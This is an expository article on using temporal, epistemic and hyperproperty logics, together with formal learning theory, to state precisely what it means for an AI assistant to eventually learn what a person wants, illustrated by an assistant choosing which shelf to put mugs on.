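# Modal and temporal logics for stating alignment properties

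## How can a claim about an AI system's future be written in logic?

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for statements about change over time, such as that something never happens, that it eventually happens, or that one condition lasts until another begins. It is a branch of modal logic, which studies expressions like "necessarily" and "possibly" that qualify a whole statement. Computer scientists use temporal logic to specify what a program must do while it runs. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want, have similar claims to make precise, for example "the system will eventually learn what people want." The English sentence gives no deadline and leaves unclear whether a system that gets things right once and then drifts away would count as a success.

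Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977) introduced the use of temporal logic for reasoning about programs. Earlier methods dealt with programs that start, finish and produce a result, so they treated correctness as a relation between input and output. These methods don't suit an operating system, which isn't supposed to halt and whose users want it to respond correctly to each request for as long as it runs. In *Temporal Logic* (2010), Lamport recalls that he expected another useless formalism when a colleague organized a seminar on the subject at Stanford, but was glad he went.

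AI agents are more like an operating system, which keeps running, than a program that computes a result and stops. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) acknowledges that specifying behaviour over time is an old subject, but argues that agents make it the default case rather than a specialist one. Its examples are that an agent should never hold two conflicting commitments at once and should eventually respond to every high-priority request. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that temporal logic has already become the dominant specification language in work on verifying agents built on large language models.

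### Runs and operators

A run, or trace, is an infinite sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂, … that represents one complete history of a system and its surroundings. Each state specifies everything relevant at one step. Real systems stop, so the usual convention, which goes back at least to the 1980s, is to repeat a finished run's last state for ever. The same definitions then cover every run. Dantas and colleagues instead use a variant for finite traces, because the plans they study have a last action. In that variant, "eventually" means "by the last action", which is a stronger claim.

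An atomic statement is one that is simply true or false in a given state, such as "the user is logged in". Linear temporal logic (LTL) builds formulas out of atomic statements with the ordinary connectives ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and with four temporal operators. A formula is true or false at a step of a run:

| Formula | Holds at step i when |
|---|---|
| ○p, "next p" | p holds at step i + 1 |
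| ◇p, "eventually p" | p holds at some step j ≥ i |
| □p, "always p" | p holds at every step j ≥ i |
| p U q, "p until q" | q holds at some step j ≥ i, and p holds at every step from i up to but not including j |

A run satisfies a formula when the formula holds at step 0, and a system satisfies it when all of the system's runs do. One can therefore think of a formula as the set of runs on which it is true. *Lecture 26*, a set of lecture notes on program verification, singles this out as the key idea to remember. The only temporal operators needed are ○ and U, because ◇p is the same as true U p, and □p is the same as ¬◇¬p.

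Pnueli's paper used F for ◇ and G for □, and these letters are still common. A separate report that Pnueli co-wrote found that a system of axioms for "sometime" could prove that something eventually happens but was inadequate for proving that something always holds, and that adding the operator ○ ("next") fixed this.

A claim about the future can be written with explicit time variables. "Whenever p, eventually q" becomes "for every time t₁ at which p holds, there is a time t₂ ≥ t₁ at which q holds". Pnueli considered this approach and judged an explicit clock too powerful, because it can express any dependence on time and so hides which features of time a proof needs. He preferred to classify claims by how many time variables they would need. "Always p" needs one, "whenever p, eventually q" needs two, and some fairness requirements on the order in which a system grants requests need four.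 Temporal operators express the simple patterns without an explicit clock.

Ordinary instructions translate fairly directly into temporal logic. McIlraith (2024), in the AI safety talk *Using Formal Languages*, gives examples for a household robot. "Do not vacuum while someone is sleeping" becomes □(sleeping → ¬vacuuming). Her rule that the bath must be between 38 and 43 degrees immediately before anyone gets in needs the "next" operator: □(○entering → warm), where "warm" stands for that range. She argues that the usual alternative, a reward function that maps each state to a number, is poorly suited to instructions like these, many of which extend over time. For example, a robot should not get half the reward for helping a passenger halfway from the car to the pavement.

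### An assistant and four shelves

An example is an assistant that puts the clean mugs away once a day on one of four shelves. The person always wants them on the same shelf but has not told the assistant which one. The assistant keeps using one shelf until the person says it is wrong. It then rules that shelf out permanently and, the next day, moves to one it has not ruled out. The person corrects the assistant only when the shelf is wrong, so the assistant never rules out the right one. However, the person does not have to correct a wrong choice, and may not do so if they are away or too polite.

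Each step of a run is one day, and three atomic statements are enough. "Fit" is true on a day when the mugs go on the shelf the person wants, "corrected" on a day when the person says the shelf is wrong, and "harm" on a day when something irreplaceable breaks. The rule about honest corrections can be written as □(corrected → ¬fit).

Suppose that the person wants shelf 3 and the assistant starts with shelf 1. One possible run is this:

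| Day | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | every later day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| fit | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| corrected | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| harm | no | no | no | no | no | no |

The formula ◇fit holds at day 0 because "fit" is true on day 4. The formula □fit fails at day 0 but holds from day 4 on. Because □fit holds at day 4, ◇□fit holds at day 0. This nested formula means that from some day on the mugs are always in the right place.

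The formula □(¬fit → ◇corrected) means "whenever the shelf is wrong, a correction eventually comes". The shelf is wrong on days 0 to 3. The correction on day 1 satisfies the condition for days 0 and 1, and the correction on day 3 satisfies it for days 2 and 3. From day 4 on, the "if" part is false, so the condition holds automatically. The formula therefore holds, but for day 3 this depends on counting a correction made that same day. Pnueli chose to count the present as part of the future, and the table of operators above does the same with j ≥ i. Under a strict reading of "eventually", on which only later days count, the formula would be false on this run because no correction follows day 3.

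"Until" can surprise people too. The formula ¬harm U fit holds on this run because day 4 is a fit day and nothing broke before it. It would still hold if the assistant smashed an heirloom on day 6. Requiring the heirloom to survive the whole run would take □¬harm as well.

In another run, the person never speaks up, and the mugs go on shelf 1 every day forever. This silent run obeys every rule of the set-up, but ◇fit is false on it. A system satisfies a formula only if all its runs do, so the assistant as described does not satisfy ◇fit.

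Some claims about an AI system concern the set of possible runs rather than any single run. "It is always possible to switch the assistant off" may be true even if nobody ever does so, in which case no single run shows it. Computer Things' *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020), a newsletter on software specification, uses a phone as its example and points out that LTL has no formula for this. Computation tree logic (CTL) can express it, because it treats the future as a branching tree and puts a quantifier over branches, A for "on all" or E for "on some", in front of each temporal operator. The claim about the switch becomes AG EF off. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) writes its response requirement for AI agents in CTL, as AG(request → AF response). Either logic would do for that requirement, since both quantifiers are "all" and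 the LTL formula □(request → ◇response) is true of the same systems. The choice matters for learning, because CTL cannot express that something eventually becomes true and stays true, as ◇□fit does. Linear time is therefore the natural place to start here.

Modal operators also have non-temporal readings. One is "the agent knows that p", which is true when p holds in every run that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. Another is "p is provable" in some fixed formal system. A third is "this agent, or this group, can bring it about that p, whatever everyone else does".

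### Safety and liveness

The formula □¬harm fails on the first day that harm occurs, and nothing that happens later can change that. But there is no particular day on which ◇fit fails, because even after a thousand days on which fit was false, it might still be true on the next.

Lamport described the two kinds of claim informally in the 1970s. A safety property means that something bad never happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definitions that the field still uses. It defines a property as any set of infinite runs, whether or not a formula describes it. Here σ is a run, σᵢ is its first i states, and αβ is the finite history α followed by the infinite continuation β.

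P is a safety property when every run σ outside P has a finite prefix σᵢ such that σᵢβ is outside P for every continuation β. That is, every violation becomes irreparable after finitely many steps.

P is a liveness property when every finite history α, however bad, has a continuation β such that αβ is in P.

The continuations in these definitions range over all sequences of states, including ones the system could never produce. ◇fit is therefore a liveness property even for an assistant whose arm reaches only shelf 1 when the person wants shelf 3. Classifying a claim as a liveness property is no evidence that the system will ever make it true. The "good thing" need not be a single event. Alpern and Schneider count "the process makes progress infinitely often" as a liveness property, although no single moment settles whether it holds.

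Adding a deadline to ◇fit turns it from a liveness property into a safety property, because any run that violates "The mugs are on the right shelf by day 7" has done so by the end of day 7. Computer Things makes the same observation about a response within 100 milliseconds. The newsletter also states that a system which does nothing satisfies every safety property. This common remark is a useful warning, but it is too strong. Doing nothing satisfies only the safety properties that prohibit something, and the newsletter's own example requires a response.

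The term "safety property" can also mislead because its meaning varies. Dantas and colleagues use it for any temporal formula that an agent's plan ought to satisfy, which would include ◇fit, but Alpern and Schneider's definition excludes ◇fit. Their definition also differs from what people generally mean by "safety" in AI, where a system that never helped anyone in an emergency might well count as unsafe.

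Many claims, including ¬harm U fit, are neither safety nor liveness properties. If harm occurs before the first fit day, no continuation of the run can satisfy the claim, so the claim is not a liveness property. The silent run, on which neither harm nor fit ever occurs, also violates the claim, but at every point a fit day could still follow, so the claim is not a safety property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property.

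Their own proof uses topology, where safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties the dense ones. *Defining Safety and Liveness* (2020) proves the result without topology, as follows. Let P be any property, and let S be the set of runs whose every finite beginning has some continuation in P. S contains P, and it is a safety property because any run outside S has a finite beginning with no continuation in P. S may also contain runs that could always have satisfied P but never did. Let L be the set of all runs except those that are in S but not in P. The runs in both S and L are then exactly the runs in P.

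We still have to show that L is a liveness property, meaning that every finite history α begins some run in L. If some run that begins with α is in P, that run is also in L. Otherwise, no run that begins with α is in S. L leaves out only runs that are in S, so every run that begins with α is in L.

For ¬harm U fit, the finite histories that can still end well are those with no harm before the first fit day. S is therefore the set of runs with no harm before the first fit day, or no harm at all if no fit day ever comes. Logicians call this the weak until, ¬harm W fit. The runs in S but not in P are those on which neither "fit" nor "harm" ever becomes true, such as the silent run (as long as nothing breaks). L excludes only these runs, so it is ◇(fit ∨ harm). L looks odd as a "good thing", since breaking an heirloom would satisfy it. But S forbids harm before a fit day, so a run can satisfy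 both S and L only by reaching a fit day. The more natural pair, which Alpern and Schneider give for "until", keeps the same S but uses ◇fit as L. Both pairs are correct, and a property generally has many decompositions.

The same paper shows that, as long as there are at least two possible states, every property is also the conjunction of two liveness properties. Liveness properties can even contradict each other. For example, "from some day on the shelf is always right" and "from some day on it is always wrong" are both liveness properties, but no run satisfies both. According to a footnote, the computer scientist Gordon Plotkin, whose comments had shaped the paper, remained unhappy with the definition for this reason. Liveness requirements may be impossible to satisfy together even when each one looks satisfiable after any history.

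Separating safety from liveness is useful because the two need different kinds of proof. For a safety property, one looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. In the shelf example, one invariant is "the assistant has not ruled out the right shelf". For a liveness property, one typically looks for a quantity that drops whenever there is progress and cannot drop forever, such as the number of wrong shelves the assistant has yet to rule out. An invariant alone is not enough to prove liveness, because the silent run also preserves it.

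### Least and greatest solutions

The silent run causes trouble in a further place, the definition of "eventually" itself. On any run, ◇p holds today exactly when p holds today or ◇p holds tomorrow:

◇p = p ∨ ○◇p

The equation X = p ∨ ○X has solutions other than ◇p, so it can't define ◇p on its own. Such a definition would be convenient in a program or a proof system, since the equation involves only the current moment and the next.

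Let p be "fit" and let X be a set of runs. We start with the empty set and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. The first round gives the runs with a fit on day 0, the second adds those with a fit on day 1, and after n rounds X contains the runs with a fit in the first n days. The union of all the rounds is the set of runs with a fit on any day. This is the least solution, contained in every other, and it is the right meaning of ◇fit.

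If we start instead with the set of all runs, the right-hand side gives back the same set, because every run either has a fit on day 0 or has a tail, from day 1 on, that is itself a run. The set of all runs is therefore also a solution, the greatest one, and it contains the silent run. The silent run has no fit on day 0, so its membership depends on its tail from day 1. That tail is also silent, so its membership depends on the tail from day 2, and so on without end. The equation doesn't fail at any step, so the greatest solution can include a run in which a fit never occurs.

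By contrast, "always p", written □p, is the greatest solution of X = p ∧ ○X. The least solution is the empty set, because iterating from the empty set never adds any states. *Intuitionistic Dynamic Logic* (2026) characterizes ◇ by a least fixed point and □ by a greatest one, in a logic that does not assume "p or not p".

Both kinds of "until" solve the equation X = q ∨ (p ∧ ○X), as Riba and Stern (2023) recall in *Liveness Properties in Geometric Logic for Domain-Theoretic Streams*. The least solution is p U q, and the greatest is p W q. If p is ¬harm and q is fit, the runs in the greatest solution but not in the least are those on which neither harm nor fit ever occurs. The liveness half of the decomposition had to remove these same runs. Anyone who defines "eventually" or "until" by its day-by-day equation must therefore also specify the least solution, because checking the equation one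 day at a time will never exclude these runs.

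## Which formula says that an AI eventually learns what people want?

At least four LTL formulas could be taken as translations of "the assistant will eventually learn where the person wants the mugs". Each one also holds on some run that nobody would call learning, and looking for such a run is a quick way to see what the formula leaves out. Whether a formula holds on a run doesn't depend on the kind of machine that produced the run, so the examples can include assistants that don't work by ruling out shelves. The person still wants shelf 3.

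### Four candidates

The formula ◇fit means that the mugs are on the right shelf at least once. An assistant satisfies it by picking shelf 3 by chance on day 0, even if it uses shelf 1 forever after.

The formula □◇fit means that the mugs are on the right shelf on infinitely many days. An assistant that ignores all corrections and rotates the mugs daily through shelves 1, 2, 3 and 4 satisfies the formula whichever shelf the person wants, because the mugs are on the right shelf one day in four. The formula still holds if the mugs are right only on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, although the share of right days shrinks towards zero.

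The formula ◇□fit means that from some day on the mugs are always right. This excludes the rotating assistant, but an assistant that uses shelf 3 out of fixed habit satisfies it without learning anything. The formula may also be stricter than some people want. If the mugs are wrong only on days 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, the share of right days tends to one, but ◇□fit is false because the mistakes never stop.

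The formula □(corrected → ◇fit) means that after every correction the mugs are eventually on the right shelf. The silent run satisfies it because it contains no corrections. The rotating assistant satisfies it too, because it always puts the mugs on shelf 3 within three days. The formula also sets no limit on the delay. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç, in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness*, study properties that give a run a number instead of true or false, such as the average time between a request and its grant. They point out that this average can be infinite even on a run where every request is granted. The average delay would be infinite, for example, if an assistant took two days to act on the first correction, four on the second, eight on the third, and so on.

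"Responds to correction" has other readings. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) lists several kinds of response, two of which matter for the mugs. The formula □(corrected → ◇□fit) requires every correction to lead eventually to a lasting fit. Theформula □◇corrected → □◇fit requires infinitely many fits only if there are infinitely many corrections, so the assistant may ignore any finite number of them. Manna and Pnueli add that no reasonable implementation could put off responding until it is clear whether the requests will go on forever. It has to try to respond to all of them, although the formula still holds if it fails finitely many times.

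Of the four candidates, ◇□fit is the strongest. It implies □◇fit, which implies both ◇fit and □(corrected → ◇fit). Neither of the last two implies the other. The silent run satisfies the response formula but not ◇fit. If fit holds only on day 0 and the AI ignores a later correction, the run satisfies ◇fit but not the response formula.

The response formula and □(¬fit → ◇corrected), the claim that a correction eventually follows any wrong choice, together imply □◇fit. On any day, either the shelf is already right, or a correction is coming and a fit will follow it. The two formulas do not imply ◇□fit, because the rotating assistant satisfies both formulas if the person corrects it on every wrong day.

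### The Manna–Pnueli hierarchy

All four candidates are liveness properties, since any finite history could be followed by nothing but fits. Alpern and Schneider's division into safety and liveness therefore puts them in the same class, but Manna and Pnueli's hierarchy distinguishes them.

The definition of the four basic classes starts with a test on finite histories, such as "the mugs were on the right shelf on the last day". We apply the test to the first day of a run, the first two days, the first three, and so on. A property belongs to a class when, for some choice of test, it contains exactly the runs on which the test passes as often as the class requires.

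| Class | Beginnings that pass | Formula for this test | Topological class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | all | □fit | closed |
| Guarantee | at least one | ◇fit | open |
| Recurrence | infinitely many | □◇fit | G-delta |
| Persistence | all but finitely many | ◇□fit | F-sigma |

The response formula □(corrected → ◇fit) is a recurrence property because it holds exactly when, at infinitely many moments, every correction made so far has had its fit.

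The topological classes are based on a distance between runs. If two runs first differ on day j, Manna and Pnueli set the distance between them at 2⁻ʲ, so runs that agree for a long time are close together. A set of runs is open if every run in it has a finite beginning that guarantees membership. The set for ◇fit is open because one fit day guarantees ◇fit, whatever comes later. A set is closed if it contains every run that its members approach. The set for ◇fit is not closed, because the runs whose first fit day is day 10, day 100, day 1,000 and so on approach a run with no fit days.

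A G-delta set is the intersection of a countable list of open sets. For □◇fit, these are "at least one fit day", "at least two fit days", and so on. An F-sigma set is the union of a countable list of closed sets. For ◇□fit, these are "fit every day from day 0", "fit every day from day 1", and so on. A run only has to be in at least one of these closed sets, and the formula does not specify which.

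The recurrence and persistence classes each contain every safety property and every guarantee property. *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, a documentation page for the software tool Spot, also shows an unnamed class of properties that are both safety and guarantee properties. "Right by day 7" belongs to this class because days 0 through 7 determine whether it holds.

Neither recurrence nor persistence contains the other. If ◇□fit were a recurrence property, some test on finite histories would pass infinitely often on exactly the runs that satisfy ◇□fit. We can then build a run that has fit days until the test passes, then one wrong day, then fit days until the test passes again, then another wrong day, and so on forever. Each stretch of fit days must end, because if it continued forever, the run would satisfy ◇□fit and the test would pass during that stretch. The test therefore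 passes infinitely often on this run, but the run also has infinitely many wrong days, so it doesn't satisfy ◇□fit. This contradiction shows that no such test exists.

Henzinger and colleagues describe a property's place in this hierarchy as a measure of how hard it is to verify. Safety and guarantee are on the first level, and recurrence and persistence are on the second, which takes more sophisticated techniques to verify. Verifying that an AI is eventually "right for good" is therefore harder than verifying that it is "right once".

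The formulas also differ in whether adding earlier history can make them false. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) work with absolute liveness properties, which are satisfiable properties φ equivalent to ◇φ. If a run satisfies such a property, it still does after any finite history is added to its start. ◇fit, □◇fit and ◇□fit are all of this kind. The response formula is not, because adding a single day with a correction to the start of the silent run makes the formula false.

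Kazemi and colleagues use these properties as goals in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards. Their agent has one uninterrupted lifetime and maximizes its long-run average reward. The more common discounted sum suits such goals badly because it gives early rewards more weight. For the person with the mugs, though, ignoring early mistakes is a weakness, since ◇□fit can hold even if the mugs go on the wrong shelves for the first thousand years.

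### One run or all runs

◇□fit comes closest to "learns for good", but it doesn't rule out the assistant with a fixed habit. No stronger formula about "fit" can do this either, because on the run where the person wants shelf 3 and the assistant always uses it, fit is true every day, which is the best possible record.

The difference between habit and learning appears only when the person could have wanted something else. Let want1, want2, want3 and want4 be new atomic statements. Exactly one of them is true throughout each run, and the system includes runs of all four kinds. The habitual assistant satisfies ◇□fit on the want3 runs but not on the others, so it does not satisfy the formula overall. The rotating assistant does not satisfy it on any run.

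An assistant that passes must end up on shelf 1 when the person wants shelf 1 and on shelf 3 when the person wants shelf 3, so something in the two runs has to make it behave differently. If the person's wishes reach the assistant only through corrections, its choices must depend on those corrections. That dependence is a fair minimal meaning of "learns". The formula contains no word for learning, but it implies this dependence by requiring one assistant to succeed for every possible person.

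The same requirement makes the result depend on how a designer describes the people. If the model includes only people who want shelf 3, the habitual assistant satisfies ◇□fit on all runs of the model. Manna and Pnueli warn of a similar gap in lists of requirements. If a specification forbids two processes from using a shared resource at once but doesn't require that each eventually get a turn, a program that never lets either in satisfies it. In the mug example, the designer has left out a kind of person rather than a formula. But if the model includes every kind of person and some never say anything, no assistant can succeed for all of them.

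### Being right without knowing it

An assistant can be right forever without being able to know that it is. To state this, we need the knowledge operator K. *Unifying Hyper and Epistemic Temporal Logics* (Bozzelli, Maubert and Pinchinat, 2014) defines K for an agent that remembers everything it has observed and can count the days. K p holds on day i of a run when p holds on day i of every run of the system in which the agent has made the same observations through day i. Adding K to LTL gives the logic KLTL.

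Suppose that the assistant observes only which shelf it uses and whether the person corrects it. It starts on shelf 3, the person wants shelf 3, and no correction ever comes. Then □fit holds from day 0, and so does ◇□fit. But on another possible run, the person wants shelf 1 and is too polite to say so. The assistant's observations are the same on both runs every day, so K want3 is false every day, and ◇K want3 is false even though ◇□fit holds.

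Corrections rule out shelves but don't always identify the one the person wants. If the assistant tries shelf 1, then shelf 2, and settles on shelf 3 on day 4, the correction on day 3 leaves two possibilities. K(want3 ∨ want4) holds from then on, but K want3 never does, because a silent person who wants shelf 4 would produce the same observations. Only a third correction would exclude the last alternative. An assistant of this design therefore learns which shelf is wanted only when that shelf is the last one it tries.

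A guarantee that the person will eventually object to a wrong shelf doesn't change this. A hundred days on shelf 3 without an objection are still consistent with the person wanting shelf 1 and objecting on day 101. The assistant is right and will stay right, but its observations never prove it. If the person always objects to a wrong shelf within a week, however, K want3 holds after a week on shelf 3 without an objection.

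Learning theory has names for these two outcomes. Bolander and Gierasimczuk (2015), in *Learning Action Models*, study agents that learn what actions do. They distinguish finite identifiability, where the learner conclusively infers the right answer in finite time, from identifiability in the limit, where it converges without any conclusive moment. *On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* (2016) defines learnability in the second way and equates it with Gold's classic notion of identification in the limit. For the mugs, the conclusive kind of learning is

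◇(K want1 ∨ K want2 ∨ K want3 ∨ K want4)

on every run. The position of K matters. K(want1 ∨ want2 ∨ want3 ∨ want4) holds from the start, since the assistant knows that the person wants one of the four shelves.

Knowing the right shelf does not imply using it either. Suppose the rotating assistant hears corrections on shelves 1, 2 and 4. K want3 then holds, but the assistant keeps rotating. This is possible because K describes only the information contained in an agent's observations, not whether the agent has stored that information, worked anything out from it or acted on it. The formula ◇□K fit requires both that the mugs eventually stay on the right shelf and that the assistant has grounds for believing the shelf is right. It implies ◇□fit because K p implies p.

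### Claims that compare runs

Whether K want3 holds in the quiet run on shelf 3 depends on the other runs in the system, in particular on whether a person who wanted shelf 1 could have stayed quiet for as long. Changing the description of what other people might do can therefore make K want3 true even if the actual run stays the same.

A claim of this kind is a hyperproperty. An ordinary property is a set of runs, so one can check each run separately. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of runs, so one must check all of a system's runs together. *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) credits Clarkson and Schneider with introducing the term. Much of the interest in hyperproperties comes from computer security, where designers want to be sure that an observer never learns a secret. A learning assistant has the opposite aim, since its observations should eventually reveal what the person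 wants.

Each run satisfies or violates ◇□fit independently of the others, so the requirement that ◇□fit hold on all runs is a hyperproperty only in a trivial sense.

Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, introduced HyperLTL for claims that relate several runs. It puts quantifiers over runs in front of an LTL formula and labels each atomic statement with the run it refers to. For example,

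∀x.∀y. (□(corrected[x] ↔ corrected[y]) → □(shelf3[x] ↔ shelf3[y]))

says that if two runs x and y have the same corrections throughout, the assistant uses shelf 3 on the same days in both. Together with the same formula for the other three shelves, it says that the assistant's choices depend on nothing but the corrections. The argument that a successful assistant must learn from corrections relied on exactly this condition, and ordinary LTL has no way to state it.

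Bozzelli and colleagues show that under the standard semantics, HyperLTL and KLTL can each express properties that the other cannot. The 2013 paper had claimed that quantifying over runs covers operators for knowledge. Bozzelli and colleagues note that an encoding of KLTL does work in an extended semantics, where quantifiers over runs can also imitate quantifiers over atomic statements.

Their example of a property that cannot be expressed in HyperLTL involves an agent that observes nothing but can still count the days. It cannot tell any two runs apart, so K ¬fit holds for it on a given day only if the mugs are wrong that day on every run. The formula ○◇K ¬fit then means that there is one day after day 0 on which the mugs are wrong on every run. The obvious attempt in HyperLTL, ∀x. ○◇¬fit[x], allows each run to have a different wrong day. A HyperLTL formula can refer to only a fixed number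 of runs, while K covers all the indistinguishable ones at once.

Bozzelli and colleagues prove that no formula in HyperCTL*, a branching-time extension of HyperLTL, is equivalent to the knowledge formula. For every number n greater than 1, they construct a pair of systems that no HyperCTL* formula of length less than n can distinguish, although the knowledge formula is true of one and false of the other. Every formula has finite length, so for every candidate there is a pair on which it fails.

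Conversely, HyperLTL can express a property that K cannot. It can state that there are two runs such that the mugs are right in the first on every day up to and including some day when they are wrong in the second, and on every day after that they are either right in both runs or wrong in both. K can move from the actual run to an alternative, but it cannot compare the two day by day.

Bozzelli and colleagues also construct a logic that contains both. It extends HyperCTL* with operators for the past and quantifiers that range over every run from the start. K p then becomes "for every run y, if the observations on y have matched the actual ones on every day so far, p holds on y". An algorithm can check such formulas on systems with finitely many states, but no fixed tower of exponentials bounds the resources it may need. The same is true of the two original branching-time logics. *Explainability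 Requirements as Hyperproperties* (2025) combined earlier results to show that a first-order logic called FO[<,E], which also covers HyperLTL, is strictly more expressive than KLTL.

### Preferences that change

In the example so far, the person has always wanted the same shelf. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2024) lists preference change among the reasons why alignment has to account for time, and notes that an AI system's own actions may cause some of the changes.

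Let "fit" now mean that the mugs are on the shelf the person wants that day, and let "change" be true on any day when the wanted shelf differs from the day before. Requiring ◇□fit regardless would be too much, since the person might change their mind every morning. A natural weaker claim is

◇□¬change → ◇□fit

which says that if the person's preferences eventually stop changing, the assistant eventually fits them for good.

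The assistant that rules out shelves permanently can violate this, even when the person always speaks up in the end. Suppose it starts on shelf 1 while the person wants shelf 3, and it moves on after each correction until it reaches shelf 3. The person then decides that shelf 1 was better and sticks with that. The assistant has already ruled out shelf 1, so it will never go back. If the assistant instead forgets past corrections and moves to the next shelf each time it is corrected, returning from shelf 4 to shelf 1, it needs at most three more corrections once the person stops changing their mind.

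The formula is equivalent to □◇change ∨ ◇□fit. Manna and Pnueli call this form simple reactivity and show that it belongs to neither the recurrence class nor the persistence class. Conjunctions of such formulas can express every LTL property, so allowing for changing preferences is enough to put the formula in the top class of the hierarchy.

If the changes never stop, □◇change is true and the formula holds whatever the assistant does. Suppose the person picks a new shelf every January. An assistant that leaves the mugs on shelf 1 forever satisfies the formula, even though it has eleven months each year to move them to the right shelf.

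To cover that person, we have to specify how quickly the assistant should catch up. Let "steady" be true on any day when the wanted shelf has been the same for the past seven days. Then □(steady → fit) requires the mugs to be right whenever the person has wanted the same shelf for a week. It implies the earlier formula, because every day is steady from a week after the changes stop. It is also a safety property, since a single steady day with the mugs on the wrong shelf violates it. But if the person changes their mind every three days, no day is steady, so this formula also requires nothing.

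## When can a claim of eventual learning be true at all?

If two people want different shelves but always give the assistant the same evidence, no assistant can satisfy ◇□fit for both of them. So whether the claim can be true depends on how much people reveal as well as how the assistant works. Formal learning theory studies which kinds of evidence are enough.

### Learning in the limit

Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) is about a learner that must work out a language from examples. Gierasimczuk's *Inductive Inference and Epistemic Modal Logic* (2023) presents the problem with sets of numbers instead of languages. The learner knows a list of candidate sets, one of which is the true set. It sees the true set's members one at a time, in any order and possibly with repetitions, and every member eventually appears. To identify the candidates in the limit, the learner must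 eventually settle on the true set for good, whichever candidate that is and whatever order its members arrive in. To identify them finitely, it must make only one guess, and that guess must be right.

The candidates {0} and {0, 1} are enough to separate the two standards. If a learner with a single guess sees only zeros, it must at some point guess {0}, and it will be wrong if a 1 appears later. A learner that may change its mind can guess {0} until a 1 appears, then switch to {0, 1}. The same method works for the infinitely many candidates {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on. The learner always guesses the set whose largest number is the largest seen so far. This guess is right once the true set's largest number has appeared, but the learner can never rule out that a larger one will follow.

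The same difference appears when an agent learns what its own actions do by comparing the state before and after each one. Bolander and Gierasimczuk prove that an agent can finitely identify deterministic actions, which have a single outcome in each state, because their model has finitely many states and the agent only has to see the action once in each. It can identify non-deterministic actions only in the limit. After a coin has come up heads a thousand times, the action could still be either "turn the coin to heads" or "toss the coin". If the agent cannot observe the effects at all, it generally cannot learn the action.

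### People, observations and questions

*On the Solvability of Inductive Problems* gives a general framework that fits preferences well. A state is one way things might be, here one kind of person. An observable property is a set of states. If the property is true of the actual person, the learner will eventually observe it or something that implies it, though this may take arbitrarily long. There are at most countably many observable properties, and all observations are true.

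A question is a partition of the states, and each cell is an answer. "Which shelf does the person want?" has four answers, and "an upper shelf or a lower one?" has two. A learner solves a question if, for every state and every order of observations, it believes the true answer from some point on. The space of states is learnable if some learner solves the finest question, which has a separate answer for each state.

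A learner verifies a single proposition in the limit if it eventually believes the proposition permanently exactly when the proposition is true. If the proposition is false, the learner must drop the belief each time it adopts it, but doesn't have to settle on the negation.

Suppose that the assistant sometimes puts mugs away wet, which breaks a house rule. Some people accept up to some number n of wet mugs in a load, and others accept any number. The person sometimes thanks the assistant for a load they find acceptable, but says nothing about one they don't. Silence doesn't show that a load was unacceptable, because the person may not have looked. The observable properties are therefore "accepts 1 wet mug", "accepts 2 wet mugs" and so on, and the assistant can never observe that the person refuses a given number.

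Propositions can be open or closed in the same way as sets of runs, with observations in place of days. If an open proposition is true, some finite number of observations will prove it. If a closed proposition is false, some finite number of observations will disprove it. A proposition is locally closed if it is the conjunction of an open proposition and a closed one.

| Claim about the person | Kind of proposition | Verifiable in the limit? |
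|---|---|---|
| accepts at least 5 wet mugs | open | yes |
| accepts at most 5 | closed | yes |
| accepts exactly 5 | locally closed | yes |
| has some limit | countable union of locally closed propositions | yes |
| has no limit | none of these | no |

The paper's first theorem is that a learner can verify a proposition in the limit exactly when the proposition is a countable union of locally closed ones. The second is that a question is solvable exactly when it has at most countably many answers and each answer is such a union. Kelly proved similar characterizations in *The Logic of Reliable Inquiry* (1996) for the special case in which the data form an infinite sequence of numbers. The 2016 paper extends them to any countable set of observable properties.

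Such a union is enough because the learner can number its locally closed pieces and search through them. At each step it looks for the first piece whose open part the observations have proved and whose closed part they have not disproved. It believes the proposition as long as this piece stays the same, and drops the belief for one step whenever the piece changes. The search eventually stops at a true piece if the proposition is true, but no piece lasts for ever if it is false. For "has some limit", the assistant briefly drops the belief each time the person accepts a new record number of wet mugs, which keeps happening if the person has no limit.

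### Locking sequences

The harder half of the theorem relies on locking sequences. Suppose a learner verifies proposition A in the limit, and A is true of some person. Then there is a finite sequence of true observations, called a locking sequence, after which no further true observations, in any order, can make the learner give up A.

Suppose there is no such sequence. Then after any finite sequence of true observations, some further true observations would make the learner stop believing A. We give the learner a complete list of observations about this person, one at a time, and after each one we add true observations that make it drop A. The resulting sequence is true and leaves nothing out, so it is a legitimate history of evidence about this person. The learner drops A infinitely often on this history, which contradicts the assumption that it verifies A.

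For each finite sequence of observations σ, the set of people for whom σ locks the learner on A is locally closed. Everyone in the set satisfies the observations in σ, which is an open condition. If someone else satisfies σ, and every finite set of true observations about them also fits somebody in the set, then σ locks the learner for them too. This is because any observation that could break the lock for them would also break it for somebody in the set. The learner then believes A about them permanently, so A must be true of them. There are countably many finite sequences, so A is a countable union of locally closed sets.

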